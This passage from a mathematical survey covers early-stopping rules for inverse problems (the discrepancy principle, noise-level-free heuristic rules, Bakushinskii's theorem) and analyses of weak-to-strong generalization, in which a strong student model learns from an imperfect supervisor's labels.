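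If the *i*-th pattern's singular value declines like *i*^(−*p*), the typical fluctuation grows like *D*^(1/2 − 2α*p*) as long as α*p* is below 1/4. For *p* = 1/2 and α = 1/4, this is *D*^(1/4), or 10 instead of 100 when *D* = 10,000. Once α*p* exceeds 1/4, the fluctuation stops growing with *D*.

Smoothing can make the rule stop too early, because the late patterns may contain signal too and the rule barely counts them. Stankewitz found that moderate smoothing widens the range of solutions for which the rule works, and can even remove the restriction to solutions with at least √*D* patterns. Too much smoothing gives worse error rates than necessary. An earlier proposal used α = 1, which is typically too much. The right amount depends on how fast the singular values decline, so the user has one more setting to choose.

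### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds a second source of randomness because it picks training examples at random. Even with fixed data, the residual depends on which examples it picked.

In 2020 Jahn and Jin analyzed the discrepancy principle for SGD with shrinking step sizes. They showed that as the noise tends to zero, the probability that the rule stops within an explicit number of steps tends to 1, and the solution converges to the true one. They did not show how fast it converges. Their proof of convergence also required two runs, one to find the stopping step and another to stop there, although in their experiments a single run was just as accurate. Computing the full residual after each single-example step would take a lot of computation, so they suggest checking it at intervals, such as once per epoch.

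*Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* supplies the missing rate, for a constant step size. It assumes the following:

- The noise is a fixed vector, and the user knows a bound δ on its root-mean-square size per observation.
- The strengths of the patterns decline at least as fast as *j*^(−β) for some β above 1, where *j* numbers the patterns.
- The solution is not too smooth: 2*r* must be below 1 − 1/β. For β = 2, this means *r* below 1/4.
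- A number ν, which is proportional to the step size, is at most 1/4.
- The safety factor is above 1/(1 − ν).

Under these conditions, the mean squared error at the stopping step has the optimal order, and the expected number of steps is at most a constant multiple of the oracle number. The constants include a term that is harmless when the patterns are spread evenly over the data but grows when some pattern is concentrated on a few observations. The measure of concentration exceeded 1,000 on two designs built from real data, so the error bound could be much larger there.

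Part of the proof is a stochastic version of the argument for Landweber iteration. Until the rule stops the run, each step reduces the expected squared error by at least a fixed amount. Since squared error cannot go below zero, the rule must eventually stop the run. This part requires no assumption about smoothness or the decline of the patterns.

The larger safety factor compensates for the jitter of SGD. The random part of each step is proportional to the current residual, which never gets much below the noise unless the method fits the noise. The jitter therefore persists and can inflate the squared residual by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − ν). If the threshold is too close to the noise, it lies below this inflated level, and the run stops only if the residual happens to dip far enough.

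In simulations with 256 runs per setting, every run stopped where the theorem's conditions held, and the median error was at most 1% above that of Landweber iteration with the same rule. But with ν = 1/4 and a safety factor of only 1.01, 98% of the runs in the harder design failed to stop within the allotted steps. In the easier design, runs with the same safety factor and a larger step size (ν = 1/2) took 31 times as many steps to stop as Landweber iteration and had 1.7 times the error.

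For random noise, the safety factor should exceed 1 by only about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, so it should be about 1.01 for 10,000 observations. But the theorem requires a factor of more than 1.14 for constant-step SGD with ν = 1/8. The paper acknowledges this conflict and proves its result for bounded noise.

When the conditions hold, the saving can be large. An earlier version of the work tested the rule on a standard inverse problem with ν = 1/8 and a safety factor of 1.2. SGD matched the accuracy of Landweber iteration while reading 42 to 45 times fewer rows of data. It did not achieve this result for a smoother solution that clearly violated the third condition.

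### Random features and wide networks

*A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2026) deals with random noise and with models closer to those used in machine learning. It starts with kernel methods, which predict the label of a new example from the labels of training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. Each label is the value of an unknown target function plus independent noise with mean zero and the same known variance σ² for every input.

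The raw residual is too unreliable here as well. Even if the model matches the target function exactly, its mean squared residual differs from σ² by an amount of order σ²/√*n*. A stopping rule based on the raw residual can't in general achieve a squared error that falls faster than 1/√*n*, although much faster rates are possible for smooth targets.

Celisse and Wahl had already proposed smoothing the residual with the training method's own filter factors. Their rule weights each pattern in the residual by the fraction of it that the method would have learned by a chosen time *T*, so patterns out of reach by then hardly count. It then compares the smoothed residual with the noise expected after the same weighting, which is σ²/*n* times the sum of the filter factors. That sum, known as the effective dimension, is roughly the number of patterns learned by time *T*.

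Nguyen and Mücke found that the rule stops too early if *T* is either too small or too large. They therefore test many values of *T* at once, each about 2.7 times the one before. With 1,000 examples, a run that has reached step 10 stops only if the smoothed residual is small enough at all of *T* = 10, 27, 74, 201 and 546. Signal that shows up at only one scale is thus enough for training to continue.

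The test requires the strengths of all the patterns, and computing them takes about *n*³ operations for *n* examples. Replacing the kernel with random features reduces this number. These features are *M* quantities computed from each input with randomly drawn settings, and training adjusts only the weights on them. Around √*n* features are enough, up to a factor for the number of inputs, which reduces the computation to about *n*² log *n* operations. For 10,000 examples, that is roughly a thousand times fewer, ignoring constants. The rule also sets *M*, by increasing it until there are enough features for the effective dimension at the stopping time.

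The main theorem bounds the squared error at the chosen stopping time, with high probability, by a constant times *n*^(−2*s*/(2*s*+*b*)). Here *s* is at least 1/2 and measures the smoothness of the target, while *b* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the patterns' strengths decline faster. No method can achieve a better rate, and the user doesn't need to know *s* or *b*. For *s* = 1 and *b* = 1/2, the rate is *n*^(−0.8). Ignoring constants, this is about 0.0006 with 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for the 1/√*n* limit of the raw residual.

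A second theorem gives the same rate for neural networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the full dataset. The networks must be so wide that training barely changes the features they compute, so they behave almost exactly like a kernel method (the neural tangent kernel regime). The theorem also requires a smooth activation function and initial weights for which the network outputs zero on every input.

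The width condition requires the number of hidden units to be at least a constant times (log *n*)⁸. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but if it were 1, a network trained on 1,000 examples would need more than five million hidden units. This figure only illustrates how fast the requirement grows, but people don't normally build networks anywhere near that wide.

The experiments tested the rule on kernel models, not on networks. In one, the target was a linear function of three inputs, the noise had variance 1, and each of 200 repetitions used 1,000 training examples. Another used 800 examples from a dataset on the compressive strength of concrete, which has eight inputs and a strongly nonlinear relationship. On both, the single-scale rule tended to stop too early, and its stopping times varied more than the multi-scale rule's. The multi-scale rule also gave lower test error and, because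 of the random features, took less computing time, but it chose slightly more features than necessary. Both are discrepancy rules, so the comparison does not show how either would do against stopping with a clean validation set.

### The noise these theorems allow

Both 2026 results assume that the size of the noise is known, and rules that don't use it need other assumptions. The two results allow different kinds of noise, and with a weak supervisor this difference matters more than the shared assumption.

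Nguyen and Mücke require noise that averages to zero for every input. A supervisor that always gives the same answer to the same question has no such noise. Its labels, including the mistakes, are an exact function of the question, and that function would be the target in the theorem. A student that met the guarantee would then converge to its supervisor.

The SGD theorem assumes only a bound on the size of the noise, so it allows noise with any pattern, including systematic errors. But systematic errors can make the bound too large to be useful. If the two possible answers are coded as +1 and −1, a wrong label is off by 2, and a supervisor with a 40% error rate has root-mean-square noise of about 1.26. A student that starts by outputting 0 for every question has a root-mean-square residual of 1. This is already below the threshold, so the rule would end training before the first step.

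## Stopping when the noise level is unknown

The discrepancy principle needs the noise level δ, and often nobody has a reliable figure for it. Anatoly Bakushinskii proved in 1984 that no rule can work out when to stop from the data alone for every kind of noise.

A stopping rule that uses only the data can fail, as the two-component example shows. Its data were (1, 0.1), the true solution was (1, 0) and the noise was 0.1. But the same data fit a true solution of (1, 1) with no noise. A rule that uses only the data stops at the same step in both cases and gives the same answer. The two solutions are 1 apart, so that answer is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the cases. Someone who knows whether δ is 0.1 or 0 can tell the two cases apart.

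### Bakushinskii's theorem

Let *R*(*b*) be the solution that a method and its stopping rule produce together from data *b*. They converge in the worst case if, for every true solution *x*,

$$\sup\{\|R(b)-x\| : \|b-Ax\|\le\delta\}\to 0 \quad\text{as } \delta\to 0.$$

In words, the largest error that noise of size δ can cause shrinks to zero as δ does. (If several solutions fit the exact data, *x* is the smallest of them.) Bakushinskii proved that a rule using only the data can achieve this convergence only if the inverse is continuous, meaning that nearly identical exact data always come from nearly identical solutions. The inverse is not continuous in an ill-posed problem such as deblurring, so no such rule exists.

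Clason gives a short proof. Take exact data $b_n = Ax_n$ that get closer and closer to other exact data $b = Ax$.

1. Since $b_n$ contains no noise, it is within δ of the exact data for $x_n$ however small δ is. Convergence therefore forces $R(b_n) = x_n$.
2. But $b_n$ is also a noisy version of *b*, with noise of size $\|b_n - b\|$, which shrinks to zero. Convergence therefore also forces $R(b_n)$ to approach *x*.

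Together these mean that $x_n$ approaches $x$, so the inverse is continuous. The argument fails for a rule that uses δ, because δ differs between the two steps and the rule can give a different result in each.

### What the theorem leaves open

In a problem with finitely many patterns, the inverse is continuous, so even full inversion converges as the noise vanishes, with an error of at most δ divided by the smallest nonzero singular value. This bound is ten times the noise in the two-component example, but a million times the noise if the smallest singular value is a millionth. Clason notes that data-only rules for such problems must depend on the dimension. In practice, the guarantee gets weaker as one represents the scene in finer detail.

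The theorem also concerns the error in the hidden cause. If only the answers matter, copying the data gives an error of exactly δ, which goes to zero as the noise does. So the theorem does not strictly apply to a student's accuracy, but the argument that two different truths could lie behind the same data still applies.

The other way around the result is to restrict the kind of noise. The proof uses noise $b_n - b$ that *A* could have produced. For a blurred photograph, such noise would look like a blurred scene, whereas sensor grain is usually much rougher.

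### Estimating the error from the data

Noise-level-free rules, which mathematicians also call heuristic rules, replace the unknown error with a quantity that one can compute, and stop where it is smallest. Hubmer, Sherina and colleagues (2022), in *A numerical comparison of some heuristic stopping rules for nonlinear Landweber iteration*, give several such quantities, including these two:

$$\text{quasi-optimality: } \|x_{2k}-x_k\| \qquad\quad \text{heuristic discrepancy: } \sqrt k\,\|b-Ax_k\|$$

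Quasi-optimality compares the current solution with the one after twice as many steps. Early in the run, doubling the number of steps adds a lot of missing signal, and later it adds a lot of amplified noise. The rule stops in between, where the solution changes least.

The heuristic discrepancy rule relies on amplified noise growing at most like δ√*k*. Once the residual is mostly noise, its size is roughly δ, so multiplying it by √*k* estimates that bound without needing to know δ. The closely related Hanke–Raus rule replaces the squared residual with the inner product of the residuals at steps *k* and 2*k*.

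In the two-component example, the rules give:

| Step | True error | Quasi-optimality | Heuristic discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.110 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.241 |
| 30 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.471 |
| 100 | 0.394 | 0.239 | 0.606 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

Quasi-optimality picks step 6, the best one, and estimates the error there almost exactly. The heuristic discrepancy rule picks step 5. But the quantities these rules minimize are far smaller at step 1,000, where the solution is terrible. By then the method has fitted nearly all of the data, so the solution has stopped changing and hardly any residual is left. Hubmer and colleagues recommend setting an upper limit on the number of steps for this reason. Here the limit would have to be below about 440 for the heuristic discrepancy rule and 680 for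 quasi-optimality.

Both rules would also stop at the same steps if the true solution were (1, 1), and the error would then be about 0.97.

Generalized cross-validation aims at the error in the answers, which makes it more relevant to a student. Kindermann and Raik (2018), in *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise*, study it for a method that penalises large solutions instead of stopping early. In terms of filter factors, the quantity to minimise is

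$$\frac{\|b-Ax_k\|}{1-N_k/n},$$

where $N_k$ is the sum of the filter factors and *n* is the number of observations. Dividing by $1-N_k/n$ corrects for the noise that the method has already fitted.

In the earlier example with 10,000 patterns and noise of variance 1, the squared residual after *m* restored patterns was about 10,000 − *m* plus the missing signal. If *m* is much smaller than 10,000, dividing by the squared denominator adds about 2*m*, giving roughly 10,000 + *m* plus the missing signal. The 10,000 is constant, so it doesn't affect where the minimum is. The other two terms are the fitted noise, *m*, and the missing signal, which add up to the squared error in the answers. The calculation works for any noise variance but assumes that every pattern contains about the same amount of noise.

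### When these rules provably work

The residual shows only the noise that the method has not yet fitted, while the damage comes from the noise it has fitted. A proof therefore needs some link between the two. For the heuristic discrepancy and Hanke–Raus rules, Hubmer and colleagues give this condition:

$$\sum_{\sigma_i^2\ge t}\frac{t}{\sigma_i^2}\,e_i^2\;\le\; C\sum_{\sigma_i^2<t}e_i^2 \qquad\text{for all small } t.$$

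Here $e_i$ is the noise in pattern *i* and *C* is a constant. The left side measures the amplified noise in patterns the method has already learned, and the right side measures the noise in patterns it has not yet learned. Quasi-optimality needs a slightly stronger condition but tends to give smaller errors when it works.

Kindermann and Raik consider a case where σᵢ² declines like *i*^(−γ) and the squared noise like *i*^(−β). The condition holds if β is less than γ + 1. White noise, which is equally strong in every pattern, has β = 0 and easily satisfies it. When β exceeds γ + 1, the noise is so smooth that *A* could have produced it from some solution, as in Bakushinskii's proof.

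Convergence can still be slow. Kindermann and Raik's general bound for quasi-optimality, at one moderate degree of smoothness, shrinks as δ^(1/4), while the best possible rate is δ^(1/2). Reducing the noise by a factor of 10,000 would then shrink the bound by a factor of 10, compared with 100 at the best rate. They recover the best rate by adding a condition on the true solution, roughly that its signal does not almost vanish from earlier patterns and then suddenly reappear in late ones. The discrepancy principle doesn't need this condition.

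### A numerical comparison

Hubmer and colleagues tested the rules on five nonlinear problems, one in two versions. They added random noise to data from known solutions and compared the step at which each rule stopped with the best possible step.

| Problem | Heuristic discrepancy | Quasi-optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear integral equation | Good at low noise, bad at high noise | Average |
| Estimating a diffusion coefficient | Good at low noise, bad at high noise | Good |
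| Electrical and ultrasound imaging, partial boundary data | Too early | Too late |
| The same, full boundary data | Good | No clear minimum |
| SPECT, a scan that maps a radioactive tracer | Good | Good |
| Auto-convolution, from laser optics | Good | No clear minimum |

At high noise, the heuristic discrepancy rule failed on the first two problems because its true minimum disappeared, leaving only a false one within the first few steps. Such false minima are common with Landweber iteration, and users trying to save computing time often mistake them for the real one. On the auto-convolution problem, the quasi-optimality rule ran to the step limit, where the error happened to be low.

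The discrepancy principle did well on all six tests, but it used the true noise level δ, and Hubmer and colleagues set its safety factor by hand, at values from 1.1 to 10. They found no heuristic rule that was best overall and recommend trying several in simulations of the problem being solved.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the heuristic rules work. Hubmer and colleagues discarded the first few steps and chose each problem's step limit after looking at the curves, including the curve of the true error, which an overseer without ground truth would not have.

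### Assuming that the noise is random

Becker (2018), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, showed that the theorem's impossibility result still holds for random noise if the noise may have any distribution with mean zero and bounded variance. Random noise might seem to avoid the result because it is unlikely to resemble exact data, but the allowed distributions include a fixed pattern of errors whose sign depends on a coin toss, which is hardly more random than a fixed error.

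For Gaussian white noise, by contrast, Becker constructed a data-only method that converges. It first estimates the noise from the differences between neighbouring observations. If each observation has independent noise of variance *s*², then

$$s^2\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j}(b_j-b_{j-1})^2,$$

provided the exact data are smooth enough for neighbouring values to nearly cancel. Becker then uses the estimate in a rule due to Oleg Lepskii, which picks the smoothest solution that agrees with all the less smooth ones to within the noise.

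For example, suppose the exact data rise steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 readings and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise contributes 0.01 to the estimated variance and the rise contributes only 0.0000005, so the estimate is very good. Now suppose there is no random noise but every reading is 0.1 too high. The differences between consecutive readings are the same as in the exact data, so the estimated standard deviation of the noise is less than 0.001.

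Jahn (2022), in *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems*, proved that a version of the heuristic discrepancy rule converges under white noise of unknown distribution. The rule restores at most half of the patterns it examines and uses the rest only to judge the result. The probability of an error above any fixed size tends to zero as the noise shrinks, but the average squared error may still grow without limit because the rule lets in a very large amount of noise in rare runs.

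In Jahn's tests on four standard problems, the rule's average error was usually less than twice the oracle's, though it was about four times the oracle's on one problem. The rule did badly when the noise was 100 times as strong as the signal, a level at which the best choice was usually to return zero. With heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces extreme values, it was much more stable on average than a discrepancy principle that was given δ. A few runs with very large errors caused most of that difference, and the two rules' median errors were almost the same.

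### Repeating the measurement

If one can measure the same thing many times, the spread of the measurements gives an estimate of δ. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, average *n* measurements and estimate the error of the average as

$$\delta_{\text{est}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\|Y_i-\bar Y\|^2},$$

where $Y_i$ is the *i*-th measurement and $\bar Y$ is the average. They then apply the discrepancy principle with this estimate. They proved that the probability of a large error tends to zero as *n* grows, without assuming any particular noise distribution. The measurements must be independent, come from the same distribution and be correct on average.

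Even then, the noise estimate is sometimes too low. Harrach and colleagues tested the method 200 times on a problem of reconstructing past heat flow, with heavy-tailed noise and 1,000 measurements per run. The root-mean-square relative error was 572, mainly because 37 runs failed. Across the failed runs in their tests, the true error in the data was on average about 1.9 times the estimate. Adding an "emergency stop", which limits how closely the method may fit the data regardless of the noise estimate, reduced the relative error to 0.66.

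More measurements help with this problem, but not with a bias that all of them share. Write each measurement as $Y_i = y + c + e_i$, where *y* is the truth, *c* is the shared bias and $e_i$ is random error with mean zero. The average contains *c* as well, so

$$Y_i-\bar Y=(y+c+e_i)-(y+c+\bar e)=e_i-\bar e.$$

The bias shifts every measurement by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their spread. Suppose the true value is 10, the bias is 2 and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. After 100 measurements, the average is about 12 and its error, estimated from the spread, is 0.1, which is 20 times too small. After 10,000 measurements, the average is still about 12, but the estimated error is 0.01. If the discrepancy principle uses this estimate, fitting will continue until most of the bias has been reproduced.

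The same happens if one asks a supervisor the same question repeatedly. The variation in its answers reveals mistakes that it makes only sometimes, but not those it makes every time. Estimating a supervisor's error rate therefore requires another source of information, such as supervisors that make different mistakes.

### What a label-only rule has to assume

In the earlier example, 40 of the supervisor's 100 labels were wrong, and the student's agreement with the labels rose from 76% to 92% while its accuracy fell from 72% to 64%. If the same 100 labels had all been correct, the student and its agreement at every step would have been the same, but its accuracy would have risen from 76% to 92%. A rule that uses only the labels and the student must therefore stop at the same point in both cases. Compared with stopping late, stopping midway gives an accuracy 16 points lower if all the labels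 are correct and 8 points higher if 40 are wrong.

Knowing the error rate would show which of these two cases holds, but not when to stop. The student disagrees with 24 labels midway through training and with 8 late in training. Suppose 40 of the supervisor's labels are still wrong, but these include only 10 of the 24 labels the student disagrees with midway and all 8 it disagrees with late. The student's accuracy then rises from 56% to 68%, so it should keep training.

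Any label-only stopping rule therefore needs an assumption, stated or not, about the supervisor's errors. Generalized cross-validation assumes that the errors are independent of one another, Becker's noise estimate assumes that they are rougher than the truth, and repeated questioning assumes that they vary from one attempt to the next. A supervisor that labels every wolf a dog each time it is asked violates all three assumptions. Designers of stopping rules for neural networks should state the corresponding assumption so that people who know the supervisor can check it.

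## The student as a filter on the supervisor's errors

Stopping early can help even against errors that a supervisor makes every time, if they lie mainly in patterns that the student learns late. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in one kind of neural network, which is simple enough that one can write down what the student has learned at every moment.

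### Random feature networks

A random feature network has two layers, and training changes only the second. The first layer computes *m* quantities from the input *x*, called features, using weights $u_i$ that someone draws at random and then leaves alone. The output is a weighted sum of these features:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varphi(\langle u_i, x\rangle)$$

The function φ is the activation. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a number, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the label.

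The supervisor has few features and the student has many. Neither has any pre-training, so size is the student's only advantage. Training takes place in two stages:

1. The supervisor gets the best possible output weights for the ground truth, averaged over all inputs. Its data contain no noise and it never runs short of examples, so it errs only because it has too few features.
2. The student starts with all its output weights at zero. It trains on the supervisor's answers by gradient descent with very small steps, has an unlimited supply of inputs, and stops at time *t*.

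### The student's path

For a very wide student, the functions it can learn break down into separate patterns $e_i$, each with its own strength $\psi_i$. At time *t* the student is

$$f_t = \sum_i \left(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\right)\langle f_{\text{supervisor}}, e_i\rangle\, e_i,$$

where $\langle f_{\text{supervisor}}, e_i\rangle$ is the amount of pattern *i* in the supervisor's answers. This is Landweber iteration in different notation. With small steps, the Landweber filter factor $1-(1-\gamma\sigma_i^2)^k$ is almost exactly $1-e^{-\sigma_i^2\gamma k}$, which gives the following match:

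| Landweber iteration | Student |
|---|---|
| Squared singular value, σᵢ² | Strength of the pattern, ψᵢ |
| Step size times number of steps, γ*k* | Training time, *t* |
| Data in pattern *i* | Supervisor's answers in pattern *i* |
| Filter factor | 1 − e^(−ψᵢ*t*) |
| Predicted data, *Ax*ₖ | Student's answers, *f*ₜ |

Because the student corresponds to the answers *Ax*, its errors escape the amplification that ruins an over-restored photograph.

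Let $f^*$ be the ground truth and let $h$ be the supervisor's error, so that $f_{\text{supervisor}} = f^* + h$. The student's error in pattern *i* is then

$$-e^{-\psi_i t} f^*_i + \left(1-e^{-\psi_i t}\right)h_i.$$

As in Landweber iteration, the unlearned signal in the first term shrinks to zero as training continues, while the copied error in the second term grows towards $h_i$. In the limit of infinite training, every filter factor is 1 and the student matches its supervisor exactly.

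### Where the supervisor's errors lie

Whether the student is better in the meantime depends on which patterns contain $h$. For a supervisor with the best possible weights, we can work out part of the answer. Suppose the target is a single pattern with mean square 1, and let *L* be the supervisor's mean squared error. The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with everything the supervisor can express, including its own output. It follows that

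$$f_{\text{supervisor}} = (1-L)f^* + g,$$

where *g* is uncorrelated with the target and has mean square *L*(1 − *L*). The supervisor reproduces the target slightly too faintly and adds a jumble of other patterns. The jumble is there because every random feature contains a little of many patterns, and the supervisor has too few features to cancel out the ones it doesn't need.

Take *L* = 0.1. The supervisor's answers contain 0.9 of the target, which contributes 0.01 to its error, and the jumble contributes the other 0.09. Suppose the target has strength 1 and the whole jumble has strength 0.01. The student's error then develops as follows:

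| Training time | Error in the target pattern | Error copied from the jumble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.0102 | 0.0004 | 0.0106 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.089 | 0.099 |

The student's error is lowest at about time 7 and stays within twice that minimum from about time 3 to time 43. Training past the minimum reduces the student's advantage over its supervisor, but in this example the student is better than the supervisor at every moment after time 1.4.

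If the jumble were as strong as the target, stopping early would only make all of the student's answers fainter.

### The quadratic limit

The student's lowest error in the table is about 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error. It can't go any lower, because the weak labels contain only 0.9 of the target and the student never learns more of a pattern than its labels contain.

A similar limit holds for any target. No filter factor exceeds 1, so the mean square of the student's output never exceeds that of the supervisor's, which is 1 − *L*. The target has mean square 1. This difference in size alone forces an error of at least

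$$\left(1-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2 \ge \frac{L^2}{4}.$$

Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is at least of order *L*² for every random feature model with an optimally trained supervisor. They also proved two results on how close the student can get:

- For networks with no activation function, learning a linear target from inputs of a particular bell-shaped distribution, the student's error is at most of order *L*², up to logarithmic factors. The limit is therefore the best possible.
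- For ReLU networks, it is at most of order *L*^1.49, again up to logarithmic factors, as the supervisor gets wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

If the supervisor's error is 0.01, an exponent of 1.49 gives about 0.001 and an exponent of 2 gives 0.0001, ignoring constants.

Squaring the supervisor's error reduces it by a much larger proportion when the error is small. When the target is a single pattern and the ceiling is zero error, the student can close at most a share 1 − *L* of the gap, which is 90% for a supervisor with an error of 0.1 but only 10% for one with an error of 0.9. The student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does. A supervisor with an error of 0.98 is barely better than one that always answers zero, and its student can't get below 0.96 on a single-pattern target, or below 0.74 on any target.

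### The window of good stopping times

Deborah Oliveira and Elliot Paquette worked out the ReLU case in more detail in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They split the student's error into bias and variance. The bias is the error of the average student, taken over all the random features the supervisor might have drawn. The variance is how much individual students scatter around that average. During training, the bias falls as the student learns more of the target, but the variance rises because the student also learns the jumble, which differs from one supervisor to the next. At the end of training, the two add up to the supervisor's error.

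In their model the inputs are points on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the patterns are grouped by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions of the inputs, degree 2 the quadratic ones, and so on. (ReLU networks of this kind have no patterns of odd degree above 1.) There are about $d^k$ patterns of degree *k*, each with a strength of about $d^{-(k+1)}$, so learning degree *k* takes training time of about $d^{k+1}$.

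A supervisor can learn a target of degree *k* only if it has clearly more than $d^k$ features. With $d^\alpha$ features, its error is about $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$. Most of that error lies in patterns of degree close to α, the limit of the supervisor's capacity. The student learns these patterns long after the target.

For example, let *d* be 10, let the target be of degree 2, and give the supervisor 10⁵ features, so that its error is about 10⁻³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the student's error depends on the stopping time like this:

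| Highest degree learned | Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10² | about 1 |
| 2 | 10³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁷ | 10⁻³ |

Even a student that trains a hundred times longer than the best time has only a hundredth of the supervisor's error. Because the range of good stopping times is so wide, even a crude rule might stop within it, provided it doesn't stop before the student has learned the target.

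Oliveira and Paquette found that the student's error falls to order *L*² as soon as the supervisor can represent the target. The earlier bound for ReLU networks showed an improvement only for supervisors with more than about $d^{2k}$ features. For this sharper result, they assumed that the random features behave like Gaussian variables with the same correlations, which the earlier bound doesn't need. They also assumed an infinitely wide student. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, a degree-2 target and *d*³ features, their formulas closely matched the errors they measured.

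### Targets with several parts

Most real tasks mix simple patterns with complicated ones, and the student learns them at different times. This does little harm if the supervisor can represent every part of the target. Training can then stop at any time after the student has learned the highest degree in the target and before it reaches the limit of the supervisor's capacity. Whatever the proportions of the mixture, the student is better than the supervisor by a factor of at least about $d^{\alpha-k}$, where *k* is now that highest degree.

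The gain can still fall short of quadratic. Suppose the same supervisor has $d^5$ features and an error of about $d^{-3}$, and the degree-2 target gains a small degree-4 part with mean square $d^{-5}$. For each part alone, the right stopping time would give the quadratic improvement. But stopping after degree 2 leaves the small part unlearned, which adds $d^{-5}$ to the error. If training continues until the student has learned degree 4, the student also copies the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the main part, which again adds about $d^{-5}$. No other stopping time does better, so the best error is about $d^{-5}$ instead of $d^{-6}$.

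The problem is more serious when part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity. Suppose the supervisor has only *d*³ features and the degree-4 part has a mean square of about 1/*d*. The supervisor learns the degree-2 part well but misses almost all of the rest, so its error is about 1/*d*. The student is wide enough to represent the missing part, but the weak labels contain hardly any of it, so the student's error stays at about 1/*d* however long it trains. Early stopping can't reduce this error, because it only removes what the supervisor wrongly added to the target.

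Supervisors also make errors because of noise in their own training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, studied this case with linear models that see each example once. They describe the student as a "spectral filter" that copies all of the supervisor's error in the patterns it has learned but only a small fraction in the others. In their simulations, the student's error was lowest partway through training, and stopping early mattered most when the task involved few patterns. They too found that some error remains, even with infinite data, if the supervisor cannot capture part of the target that the student could represent.

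### Fewer labels can do the work of stopping

In Medvedev and colleagues' network, the student must stop training early to beat its supervisor, because it can represent the supervisor's answers and sees an unlimited number of them. A student that matches them all computes the same function as the supervisor, errors included. With a limited number of weak labels, however, many functions fit every label, and the one that training finds may be closer to the truth than the supervisor is.

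*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a minimal version of this idea. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same *p* inputs, and each is trained to the smallest coefficients that fit its labels exactly. If the student has at least *p* weak labels, it ends up identical to its supervisor. If it has *m* labels, with *m* below *p*, it keeps on average a fraction of each pattern in the supervisor's coefficients. These fractions lie between 0 and 1, are larger for stronger patterns, and add up to *m*. They behave much like filter factors, with the number of labels in place of training time.

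This filter also works only if some patterns are stronger than others. If all have equal strength, the student keeps the same fraction *m*/*p* of everything, right or wrong, and gains nothing. The paper lets the strength of the *i*-th pattern decline like $i^{-a}$. For *a* between 1 and 2 and a large *p*, the student is better than the supervisor for any *m* that is a fixed share of *p*, such as 10% or 90%. For *a* between 2 and about 2.4, it is better only above a critical share. With a very noisy supervisor, the numbers of labels for which the student is better can form two separate ranges.

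The paper also uses the linear networks of Medvedev and colleagues, but trains the student to convergence. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it has few enough labels or few enough features. If both numbers exceed the number of inputs, the student copies the supervisor. Both papers use the same networks, so the need for early stopping must come from the unlimited labels and very wide student in Medvedev and colleagues' work.

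### When more labels make stopping necessary

Unlike random feature networks, real students can learn new features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* covers this case with small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters to every part of an input. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. The linear supervisor learns the easy signals but can only guess on inputs that contain hard signals alone. The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy signal.

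When weak labels are scarce, the student mostly memorises the noise in each example and eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones. If the number of labels is above a threshold, the student still generalises with very small error, so it can succeed without early stopping. Below a similar threshold, it does little better than its supervisor.

When labels are plentiful, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. The paper proves that, at some point early in training, the student correctly answers every training example, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly. In experiments, further training often removed this advantage, though the paper doesn't prove that it must. The paper suggests this happens because the student already fits the correctly labelled examples, so the mislabelled ones dominate the later steps and push it to unlearn the hard signals.

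The experiments used a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy:

| Weak labels | What happened |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted all of them and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | It ended above the supervisor's accuracy |
| 20,000 | It became nearly perfect early on, then got worse |

Students trained for 300 epochs on modified images of handwritten digits showed a similar but much weaker trend. They were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The students' accuracy varied by one to four points between runs, and each setting had only five runs, so the decline from 1,000 to 2,500 labels could be partly chance.

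### A penalty instead of a stopping time

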